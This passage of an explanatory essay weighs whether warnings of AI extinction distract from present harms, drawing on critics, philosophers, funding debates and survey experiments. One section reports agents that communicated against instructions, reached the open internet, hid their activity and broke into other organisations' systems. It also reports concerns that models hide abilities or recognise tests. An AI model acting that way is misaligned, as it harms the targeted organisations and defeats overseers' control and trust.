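The editorial's explanation holds only if talk about extinction causes officials to hear less from affected people. Technology executives may have just as large a share of the seats at hearings on privacy or social media, where extinction never comes up. If so, the imbalance has more to do with money and access. The forum where Schumer asked about p(doom) is evidence for both sides. Civil rights groups and non-profit researchers attended alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, so they had not been excluded, but they had to begin with a question about doomsday.

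### Small by comparison

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for her work with Gebru on racial and gender bias in facial analysis, gave a different account in October 2023. She said that treating hypothetical harms as more important than existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". This could happen even if a senator had plenty of time for both, because the larger harm can make the smaller one look trivial. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people comes to eight million expected deaths, which makes the tens of thousands of parents in the Dutch scandal seem few.

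Richards and colleagues object to an extreme form of this calculation, which they liken to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, multiplying it by any probability above zero gives infinity, which outweighs any ordinary harm. They point out that nobody sets priorities like this in real life. Most people who warn about AI don't use infinities, but very large finite numbers can have much the same effect.

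Janet Haven, head of the research institute Data & Society, told the Senate's AI forum that doomsday scenarios should not distract Congress from harms Americans were already suffering. She wrote that earlier politicians who tried to prevent nuclear war had clear evidence of what the weapons did, but that no comparable evidence showed that AI's existential threat deserved lawmakers' "undivided attention". Few people had asked lawmakers for their undivided attention, and the Center for AI Safety's statement had not.

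Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) introduces a letter from civil-society groups about the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that had just gained an AI Safety Institute. The groups wanted the new institute to cover the whole range of algorithmic harms, and asked that emerging concerns not overshadow well-known ones that still needed investment.

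NIST is a good place to look for this effect because it had to deal with both kinds of harm on one budget. If its work on bias kept its staff and funding while the safety institute grew, the fear was misplaced. The effect is harder to see in philanthropy. A donor who worries about extinction might otherwise have paid for pandemic research or malaria nets, in which case groups working on biased algorithms lose nothing. Buolamwini's explanation also depends on people taking present harms less seriously after hearing about extinction. They might instead conclude that AI is dangerous in general and take present harms more seriously.

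### Apocalypse or salvation

Lennard wrote in September 2026, just after Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk joined calls for a slowdown. She describes the story they tell as "thick with theological overtones", with humanity approaching a threshold that leads to either destruction or salvation. Such a story has no place for military AI or data centres, or for the usual remedies against a powerful industry, such as refusing planning permission or banning a product from classrooms. These remedies can look petty when the survival of the species is supposedly at stake, although they are among the few decisions about AI that ordinary voters can influence.

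In the KQED interview, Bender says that people who expect AI to kill everyone and people who expect it to solve every problem both believe that it is imminent and inevitable. That belief leaves no reason to campaign against it. Gebru thinks the two predictions also carry a message about who should be in charge. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she paraphrases it as a promise of utopia if the "good guys" control the machine and a threat of apocalypse if anyone else does. That message leaves the public to choose between companies. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) would rather ask whether a democratic majority anywhere wants such systems at all.

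"Inevitable" doesn't fit everyone who warns of extinction. A person who asks for a pause or a ban presumably thinks that one is possible. Senator Sanders hosted a panel on AI's existential threat in 2026, which Bender and Hanna (2026) criticized in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*. By September he had announced a bill, an ordinary political remedy. In October, during nationwide walkouts to "freeze AI", protesters took their signs to a meeting of Memphis City Council. Their fears may have been mixed, but they still saw a point in appealing to local government.

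Lennard's own evidence weakens her argument here. She was suspicious of the executives' timing because opposition to data centres and classroom AI was growing, but it was growing after more than three years of prominent warnings about extinction. The opposition might have grown faster without the warnings, but they clearly did not stop it. There would be better evidence for her argument if people who accept the warnings lost more interest in local or workplace campaigns than similar people who had not heard them.

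Some dangers also fall between her two endings. Higdon describes how the security firm Wiz used AI tools from Google and OpenAI to find critical flaws in PHP, the programming language that runs roughly 70% of the web. This present danger came from the growing power of frontier AI, and developers fixed it through routine maintenance, quickly releasing a patch.

### The argument from ancestry

Another of Gebru's arguments concerns where the fear of extinction came from. She and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres calls transhumanism, the project of radically enhancing humans through technology, the "backbone" of the bundle.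 Torres says early twentieth-century eugenicists developed it by asking why anyone should stop at breeding better humans when they might create a superior species. The other movements added the ideas of colonising space and of a runaway machine intelligence, along with a habit of adding up costs and benefits over enormous populations.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom connects several of these movements. *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* (Crary, 2026) recounts that Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and coined the term "existential risk" in 2002 for threats to humanity's potential to become posthuman. A year later he argued that reducing the risks to space settlement should be the highest moral priority, because settling space would allow so many more people to live. On this view, the worst thing about extinction is the loss of trillions of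 future lives, and the troubles of people alive today matter much less by comparison. Torres also argues that those who fear superintelligence and those who want to speed it up share one vision of the future, and differ mainly over how likely AI is to kill everyone before that future arrives. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* adds that the eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build artificial general intelligence, and that its members use the language of safety "to evade accountability".

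Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions that outsiders would find strange, much as Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections, and that the acronym helps to explain them. But Brennan denies that the seven movements form a single ideology. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and large effective altruist funders pay for help to people alive now as well as for work on the far future. Most people who worry about AI also think the danger is decades away at most. Brennan therefore thinks the real dispute is about facts. Someone who believes that AI may well kill everyone within 30 years has reason to worry, whatever they think about trillions of future people.

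That seems right for anyone who puts the risk at, say, one in ten. Eight billion deaths would be terrible on any moral view, and the origins of an idea do not show that it is false. Those origins matter more when the probability is tiny, because the case for acting then rests mostly on the trillions of people who might live in the future. Gebru recalls someone telling her, over a decade ago, that even a minuscule chance of extinction made AI the most important thing to work on, because so many people will live in the future. Brennan replies that hardly anybody reorganises their life around odds of one in a billion. Gebru's anecdote and Brennan's general impression do not settle how common such reasoning is. The argument from origins would also lose force as the fear spread to people outside these movements. Sanders, for example, is not regarded as a transhumanist, although his panel included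 Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.

### Critics who deny the risk and critics who rank it lower

Bender and Hanna don't think there is any such catastrophic risk to weigh. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they call AI's potential to wipe out humanity "imagined", and *The AI Con* says that estimates of p(doom) are based on fantasy instead of data. Gebru told Duran in November 2026 that "magical machine gods don't exist".

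Other critics dispute only the priority of the risk. Richards and colleagues call extinction through superintelligence very unlikely but possible, and want some research on it to continue. Haven grants that doomsday is "to be sure, a risk". AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to giving superintelligence outsized attention when today's models already need governing. Lazar and colleagues think extreme risks should be discussed but should not dominate the conversation, since other AI risks are as important and much more urgent. Their judgement of urgency, made in May 2023, relied on the belief that runaway AI was some way off and would require an unforeseeable scientific advance. Evidence that it was closer should therefore change their ranking, but would not change Bender and Hanna's position unless it first changed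 their view of what these systems are.

The two groups can be scathing about each other. Bender and Hanna's podcast began as a mocking commentary on a blog post by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the Google vice-president who co-wrote the essay on limited attention. They write that "every single paragraph was oozing AI hype".

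## Must concern for one kind of harm come at the expense of the other?

Concern about extinction can reduce concern about present harms, but it doesn't have to. The outcome depends on whether the two problems compete for the same limited resources, and on whether interest in one raises or lowers interest in the other. People who argue about whether one distracts from the other often assume answers to both questions without evidence.

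### Four alleged effects

In a November 2025 paper in *Ethics and Information Technology*, Swoboda and colleagues tried to state the argument precisely enough to test it. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, on investment, executives' influence, companies' framing of the debate, and legislation. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion that it does distract from them follows logically, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

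Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that warnings of extinction drove this. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors, and the rush that followed alarmed other people. They add that extra money could support work on present harms as well as future ones. That is possible, but investment also pays for data centres, so it can make some present harms worse even without drawing attention away from them.

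Executives are prominent in the debate too, though academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. Swoboda and colleagues attribute the executives' influence to the money and power they already had. They point out that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates while playing down the dangers of their products. This is a reasonable explanation of why ministers listen to rich companies, but it explains little about what happens when executives play the dangers up.

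The evidence on how companies frame the discussion is weaker. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. Swoboda and colleagues treat this as a sign that companies worry about immediate harms to their brands. But Pichai was responding to a scandal, so his statement is little evidence of what companies discuss when they can choose the subject. More usefully, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged in a complaint that the company's contracts stopped staff from warning regulators about risks, which would be odd behaviour for a company that wanted the public to hear about danger. Swoboda and colleagues also think that using extinction as a distraction would be risky, since frightened politicians might regulate more.

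In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. So politicians can evidently attend to present harms while other people talk about extinction. But the vetoed bill still used up hearings and staff time, so the veto doesn't show that the bill took nothing away from work on present harms.

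Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", though they allow that existential-risk talk could cause some distraction. That seems a fair description of the evidence critics had offered, but the claim may still be true, and the evidence against it is also thin. The paper relies on a single blog post from December 2023 for trends in public interest and funding. When it addresses causes, it mostly offers plausible alternative explanations, without measurements to support them.

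The reconstruction also leaves out some of the better versions of the claim. Richards and colleagues had argued that institutions can attend to only a few problems at once, and Buolamwini had argued that an enormous hypothetical harm draws resources away from a real one. Either argument could be right even if none of the four effects existed. Swoboda and colleagues say that they did not aim to interpret individual critics exactly. Their references omit Jecker (2024), a journal paper arguing that the "headline-grabbing nature" of existential risk diverts attention from sharing AI's risks and benefits fairly.

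Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and has an obvious interest in the answer. The paper lists his affiliation on its first page. The affiliation is a reason to check the paper's choice of evidence, but it doesn't affect the logic, which readers can check for themselves.

### Substitutes and complements

After Scott Alexander replied to Acemoglu in 2021, some readers defended Acemoglu by arguing that the public has only so much interest in AI. Alexander answered them the next day in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* by comparing other pairs of concerns. He asked why nobody tells people to stop worrying about police brutality and worry about police faking evidence instead. Those two complaints help each other, because either one makes people more willing to believe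 that the police do wrong. He added that nobody tells people to worry less about Republican obstruction in Congress and more about new COVID variants in poor countries, because those subjects have too little to do with each other.

If related worries help each other and unrelated ones don't interact, few pairs of worries could compete. The closest parallels to the AI dispute set a large, speculative danger against a smaller, certain one. Someone could say that people should think about the civil war then going on in Ethiopia instead of nuclear war, or about patients dying of pneumonia today instead of pandemic preparedness. Alexander thought nobody would seriously make those arguments either.

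Alexander borrowed a distinction from economics. Two goods are complements if more of one makes people want more of the other, as with printers and ink, and substitutes if it makes them want less, as with butter and margarine. The distraction claim assumes that worry about extinction and worry about present harms are substitutes, and Alexander joked that this would make them the only such pair in "the entire intellectual universe".

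However, he also remembered an article arguing that money for research into curing disabilities should go to social support for disabled people instead. A charity or agency with one budget for disability does have to choose between the two.

Climate policy offers a better-documented case. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found that about 70% of participants would introduce a carbon tax when it was the only measure on offer. Support fell when they could also choose a "nudge", a mild measure to enrol households in green energy. Hagmann told Carnegie Mellon University that many people seem to view nudges as substitutes for such taxes "instead of the complements they were always intended to be".

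The participants were choosing between remedies for one problem, whereas Alexander compared worries about different problems. But politicians also choose remedies, and a legislator who has just voted for a law on frontier AI may feel they have done enough about AI for the year, even if the law does nothing about hiring software. A law on deepfakes could also make the same legislator less interested in preventing extinction.

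The pandemic also let researchers test whether one worry displaces another. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, compared surveys, news and Twitter posts in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried about it more, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less.

If AI works the same way, newspapers could drop stories about biased software without their readers worrying any less about it, and a survey of their worry would not detect the lost coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats survey experiments on AI as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as an answer to what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and choice of experts. COVID-19 is an extreme comparison, though,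 because it closed schools and filled hospitals, and no warning about superintelligence has dominated public life to that extent.

### Share and amount

Critics can also be right that present harms get a smaller share of AI coverage than before, while defenders, looking at the same figures, are right that coverage of those harms has grown. Suppose newspapers run 100 stories about AI a month, 60 of them about present harms. Several famous scientists then warn of extinction, and some months later the papers run 160 AI stories a month, 70 of them about present harms. The share about present harms has fallen from 60% to 44%, but the number has risen by ten.

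Neither of them has yet shown how the warnings affected coverage of present harms. That depends on how many stories about those harms newspapers would have run without the warnings. If a popular new chatbot would have raised the number to 85 a month, the warnings reduced it by 15. If the number would have stayed at 60, the warnings added ten. Nobody can observe the same month without the warnings, so researchers have to estimate their effect, for instance by comparing newspapers that covered the warnings heavily with similar ones that didn't.

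Whether the number of stories about present harms matters more than their share of AI coverage depends on what the stories are for. A family that has lost its benefits may need only one good investigation to get the money back, whatever else the paper prints. But if a busy minister reads only the two or three most prominent AI stories each week, publishing more of the others does little good. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticizes the "outsized attention" to superintelligence. This is a complaint about share, so a rise in the number of stories about present harms would not fully answer it.

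Critics are right that the two concerns compete when the total time, money or number of seats is fixed, because a larger share for one leaves less for the other. If a committee has three hours for a hearing on AI, an hour on superintelligence leaves two for everything else. The same is true of the agenda of a two-day summit, the seats on an advisory board, or a regulator's annual budget. Even then, one speaker can sometimes address both concerns.

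The total attention given to a subject rarely stays fixed for long. A technology reporter who spends a week on the risk of extinction from AI will probably write less about hiring software that week. But editors can move more reporters onto a subject that readers care about, as they did with Ukraine in 2022. A legislative committee can also hold another hearing, and public alarm about AI may persuade it to.

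Whether funding for one kind of harm takes money from the other depends on the donor. Alexander pointed out that money for long-term AI risk came from donors such as Elon Musk and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risks. If the fund had given up on AI, it would probably have turned to nuclear war or pandemics. He suspected that opinion writers found superintelligence so silly that they saw no loss in cutting its funding, and that they overestimated how easily they could persuade the donors. His argument is strong for private donors with settled interests but weaker for government agencies, whose officials may be able to move money from one kind of AI research to the other.

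Researchers' time is harder to divide between the two kinds of harm, because they can call for different technical work. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates harms that arise because AI is good at something from harms that arise because it does its job badly, such as predictive policing that copies the bias in its training data. Someone who worries about incompetence may want researchers to stop chatbots from making things up, while someone who worries about competence may see little benefit in that, or even some danger, since a more accurate model could be more useful to a person planning an attack. Similarly, Swoboda and colleagues say that removing biased and toxic material from training data may reduce present harms but, on some accounts of existential risk, would do nothing to prevent extinction.

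### Who gains standing

Some people who fear extinction suspect, more cynically, that the two sides are competing for standing more than for attention. The same people generally complain about both police brutality and faked evidence, so if the public comes to trust them on one, they get a better hearing on the other. In AI, the best-known advocates on each side are different people. If a government acts to prevent extinction, it implies that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of it, was right and that Gebru was wrong. Officials might then take Gebru less seriously on facial recognition too, even though nobody had refuted her work on it.

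Drug policy has a similar pattern. Someone who wants methadone clinics may well call a war on drug cartels a distraction, and the charge sounds natural because the people who want the war usually oppose the clinics.

AI safety and AI ethics seem to have partly separate research communities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. But among authors with at least two papers, 51% had published work that matched keywords from both fields. Keywords are a crude guide to what a person cares about, but this overlap suggests that the researchers are less divided than the collaboration figure implies.

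Unlike a shortage of newspaper space, the standing explanation would account for the bitterness of the dispute. But it is hard to test, because its supporters don't claim that anyone consciously reasons this way. It also gives too little weight to the simpler possibility that many critics sincerely think the risk is imaginary.

Such a critic would compare the present harms of AI to police corruption, and the harms that AI safety researchers worry about to demonic possession. If the newspapers were full of stories about officers possessed by demons, and a reporter asked a police reformer for her opinion, she would naturally answer that demons are a distraction from corruption. She would be right at least to spend the interview on corruption.

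She might still gain something from the panic, because it would make people trust the police less and a tactful reformer could try to turn their anger towards corruption. But she would also have good reasons to keep her distance. If no demons appeared, the public might laugh at everyone who had criticised the police. Worse, the believers might persuade the city to spend its reform budget on exorcists. Whether the two causes help each other therefore depends partly on what the believers want the city to do. Similarly, a critic who considers superintelligence a fantasy could still welcome the pause letter's call for developers to be liable for harm, but object to a law that covers only future models.

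The comparison with demons persuades only people who already think the risk of extinction is close to zero. With anyone else, the argument about distraction becomes an argument about how likely a catastrophe is.

### Small harms that add up

Most of this dispute treats present harms and existential risk as separate. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, told CNN that year that his concerns were different from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that the kinds of harm Gebru studies could accumulate into an existential catastrophe.

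Kasirzadeh uses "decisive" for the usual picture of existential risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, such as the creation of a superintelligence with harmful goals, causes the catastrophe. In the "accumulative" picture, smaller disruptions build up and interact, gradually weakening society until an event that a healthier society might have survived triggers an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar in that each emission does little damage but the total may do a great deal.

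Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040 that involves no superintelligence. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power grids and communication networks. Surveillance is almost universal, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents, and financial markets, already unstable, collapse. Riots follow, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

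One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But most economies recovered within a few years, so the pandemic is better evidence that a shock can spread quickly than that the damage would be permanent.

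It may also be impossible to predict how so many small disruptions will combine. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity a strength of the theory, because it is more realistic than a story about one machine and encourages governments to watch for early warning signs. But a regulator would have to know which combinations of harms are dangerous and how close society is to the threshold. Kasirzadeh admits that researchers still need methods to determine both, and suggests computer simulations as a next step. The scenario includes engineered pathogens alongside the attack on power grids, and many AI safety researchers already worry about misuse of that kind. It is much less clear how much bias or surveillance would add to the danger.

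If the accumulative theory is even partly right, someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to fund work on deepfakes or surveillance. That reason does not extend to every present harm, and Kasirzadeh accepts that some social risks have no existential implications. The wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff was a serious wrong even though it probably did not affect the survival of civilisation, and help for people like her should not depend on a link to extinction.

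Kasirzadeh also expects decisive and accumulative risks to need different institutions. Decisive risks call for central control of advanced AI, with international monitoring similar to that for nuclear weapons. Accumulative risks call for many bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for trouble spreading between banks. Even a government that accepted the whole argument would have to decide how to divide its budget between the two.

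## Does the answer depend on how likely a catastrophe is?

Much of the disagreement over whether AI safety concern is a distraction would go away if the two sides agreed on how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. Two people who both put the risk at 1 in 1,000 could still disagree about companies' motives or whom to help first, but neither could call the other's concern a fantasy.

### Big bang, low bar

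The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks many critics set the wrong standard of proof. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a response to *Nature*'s call to stop talking about doomsday, he argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Multiplying the size of a loss by its probability gives the expected loss, which is one way to make the principle precise. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 8 billion lives is an expected loss of 80,000 lives. This figure is an average over many imaginary worlds that face the same odds, and in each of them either everyone dies or nobody does. It is useful for comparing dangers of different sizes. Suppose a government investigates any hazard with an expected loss of at least 100 lives. It could ignore something that might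 kill 1,000 people if the probability were below 1 in 10. For something that might kill everyone, the cut-off would be 1 in 80 million.

Price uses examples from engineering to suggest a tolerable level of risk. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophic shuttle failure, though their engineers thought the real figure was about 1 in 100. Only seven people were aboard Challenger, so Price wants a much stricter limit for AI and suggests commercial aviation, with roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a "very crude upper bound". The bound is crude partly because AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. A limit of 1 in 10 million for each new model would be far looser than the same limit for the whole future of the technology.

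Price also argues that the burden of proof should fall on whichever side's mistake would be worse, borrowing two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency doctors test many healthy people with chest pain, because sending home someone who is having a heart attack is the worse error. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting the innocent is worse. With AI, Price puts the burden on people who would dismiss the danger, and asks whether they have allowed for the chance that they are wrong. Suppose a sceptic is 99% sure that the risk is zero, but sees a 1% chance that those who put it at one in ten are right. The sceptic's overall estimate is then 1 in 1,000, which is still far above Price's limit.

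### Where the arithmetic stops helping

An expected death toll is only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it, and estimates of that probability differ enormously. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported an estimate for the next decade by Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at the company. His figure implies an expected loss of more than 800 million lives, while a one-in-a-million chance implies 8,000. Stating the disagreement in lives makes it more vivid but doesn't help settle it.

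Price replies that people who manage risks usually have to work with rough, disputed estimates from expert judgement. Nobody had run large trials of the shuttle either, and doing nothing is also a choice. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to wait for a reliable number, although the shuttle engineers could examine the seals that worried them and nobody has yet been able to examine a superintelligence.

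A second problem is that even a tiny probability can justify almost anything if the stakes are high enough. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger demands your wallet and says that if you refuse, he will use magic to kill a million people. You don't believe him, so he raises the number to a trillion, and then higher. If you always act on the expected loss, and your doubts don't grow as fast as his numbers, he will eventually name a number so large that you have to hand over your wallet.

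Price calls this a reasonable objection but thinks it irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". That answers the objection to Hubinger's argument, but not to someone who fails to persuade the critics of a 10% risk and then argues that even a minuscule one would be enough. Counting only people alive today limits the problem, since a one-in-a-billion chance of killing them all comes to just eight expected deaths. The expected loss at such odds becomes huge only if one adds the trillions of people who might live in the future, which is the reasoning Gebru and Torres object to.

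Even an accurate expected loss would not show how much to spend, because that depends on what extra effort achieves. If the risk is 1 in 100,000 and a $10 million research programme would cut it by a hundredth, the programme saves 800 expected lives. If nobody knows what research would help, it may save none, and the same money might do more good if spent on correcting software that wrongly accuses families of fraud. Price says that his principle has implications for dividing time and money, but a low bar for taking a danger seriously does not justify giving that danger most of the budget. *Nature*'s editors would have more trouble accepting the principle than Richards and colleagues, who can accept it without changing their minds because they want some research on extinction to continue but do not want it treated as a global priority.

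### Why sceptics think the chance is tiny

One common reason given for doubting a catastrophe is that language models have no goals. An article in The Wire Science says there is "no obvious path" from models that predict the next word, sound or pixel to an AI that could form hostile intent or defeat every effort to contain it. Bender and Hanna similarly describe these systems as elaborate autocomplete. On this view, people who warn of a takeover mistake fluent text for a mind with its own plans.

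But developers have since built agents out of such models. An agent can cause harm while completing a task without hating anyone or wanting anything in the human sense. The danger depends on whether it will take steps that people have forbidden and whether they can stop it. The argument about goals is therefore a better reason to doubt stories about malice than to doubt that agents can be dangerous.

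The other main reason is that people would have time to intervene. Richards and colleagues draw on biology to support this, writing that species have wiped out others by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment, and that greater intelligence was not the deciding factor. Early plants, for instance, probably helped cause a mass extinction by altering the atmosphere. They think none of these causes applies to current AI, because people supply what it runs on, decide whether to arm it and choose how many data centres to build. A superintelligence would presumably understand that it depends on people, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, and want to keep humanity alive.

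An AI might instead trick people into building power stations or firing weapons for it. Richards and colleagues would counter this with the same defences used against today's scams. They expect each step towards a fully automated economy to be slow and visible, so people would know in advance if the danger was becoming credible. Their argument depends on people noticing the warning signs and acting on them, even when companies in a profitable industry would rather carry on.

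They also infer from researchers' behaviour that most don't really believe in the risk, since people who did would want to stop AI research or have governments control it as they do nuclear weapons. This challenge was reasonable in 2023 but has since weakened. Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced research until the United States has a strict safety regime, and direct the government to seek international treaties.

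Some sceptics accept that AI could cause a disaster but expect a person to be responsible. Lazar and colleagues argue that a "rogue human" with an AI will probably be able to do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. This argument affects which danger should take priority more than it reduces the total danger.

### Agents outside their test environments

The events of summer 2026 bear on both of the main arguments. According to Phillips, OpenAI had told its agents not to use the web and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents communicated anyway, got onto the open internet and tried to hide their activity while they broke into another company's systems. The Wire Science's claim about containment now needs at least the qualification that agents built from language models can get past some of the barriers around them and act against explicit instructions.

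Anthropic's cases are more ambiguous. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them a real connection. A model that believed what it was told would have thought it was attacking a practice target. The models also lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products.

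In a letter to Congress, Anthropic said that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show that the models had bad goals. It later backed away from the letter. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the company could have handled this better. The misconfiguration and bad goals may both have contributed, since a wrong setting explains how a model reached the internet but not everything it did there.

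The dates matter more for the argument that people could intervene in time. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. People did discover the problem and tell those affected, which supports Richards and colleagues. But it took seven months to notice one case at a company that says it worries about this kind of problem, and a more capable system might leave fewer traces.

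These incidents undermine the confidence that something like them could not happen, and a very low estimate of the risk often depends on that confidence. But none of them came close to killing anyone, and they do not show that the agents wanted power or would have resisted being switched off. The left-wing magazine publisher Nathan Robinson asked in September how AI would actually kill every person on Earth, and a break-in at a software company does not show how it could.

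### A low risk, for now

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the closest thing to an outside judgement on current models. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that misalignment, meaning behaviour or goals that conflict with what developers intend, was unlikely to lead to catastrophe, partly because its models probably could not hide strong abilities. It acknowledged that it could be wrong if the models were hiding more than it believed, recognised tests more often than it realised, or changed suddenly as they grew.

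Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

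METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) draws on far more private data to consider the danger that AI will speed up AI development. It agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Sceptics can fairly cite both reviews against anyone who says that the models of mid-2026 were about to destroy humanity. The reviews give much less support to the idea that extinction will stay improbable, because models' limited ability protects people only temporarily. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of the tasks models can complete, mostly in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. They also found that progress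 was getting harder to measure, so evaluators may be slower to notice when models are no longer too limited to be dangerous. But skill at long software tasks falls far short of the ability to kill everyone, and neither review estimates the probability of extinction.

### An argument on the left

Phillips accepts that readers who have heard such warnings before have reason to be suspicious. People once predicted disaster from overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug, self-copying nanotechnology and black holes made by a particle collider, and many of the same Silicon Valley circles had recently oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse. But he points out that in the story of the boy who cried wolf, a wolf does eventually come, and false alarms are dangerous because people stop checking.

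Phillips also notes that many of those calling for precautions are independent academics, regulators or whistleblowers. His examples include Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of AI's risk to the banking system, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which has moved from ethical concerns to cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. Bailey's warning is about banks, not extinction, and a critic could cite the institute's move as a case of distraction from present harms. Phillips allows for at least the first point when he concludes that a person can find extinction implausible and still think advanced AI is far more dangerous than those who dismiss it as hype admit.

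*Jacobin*, the socialist magazine that published Phillips's article, also ran the opposing case. In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published the day before his article, Richard Seymour called extinction a fantasy that distracts from real damage. A week after Phillips, Branko Marcetic argued in *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that nobody needs to wait for a catastrophe to see the havoc AI is causing. He blames some of it on exaggeration, because people who overrate AI use it in war and health care before it is ready and trust its answers when they are wrong. Phillips could agree with that and still worry about what later models will do. Seymour's argument would be harder for him to accept, because it works only if the danger is imaginary.

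## Have public concern, money or research moved away from present harms?

Experiments and polls give little sign that people have lost interest in AI's present harms. Shifts in news coverage and funding are harder to judge, because public worry about a problem doesn't guarantee that editors will cover it or that foundations will fund work on it.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi ran the most direct test so far in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Their three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, had 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they could not easily pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

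Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that any difference between the groups would come from the subject, not the writing.

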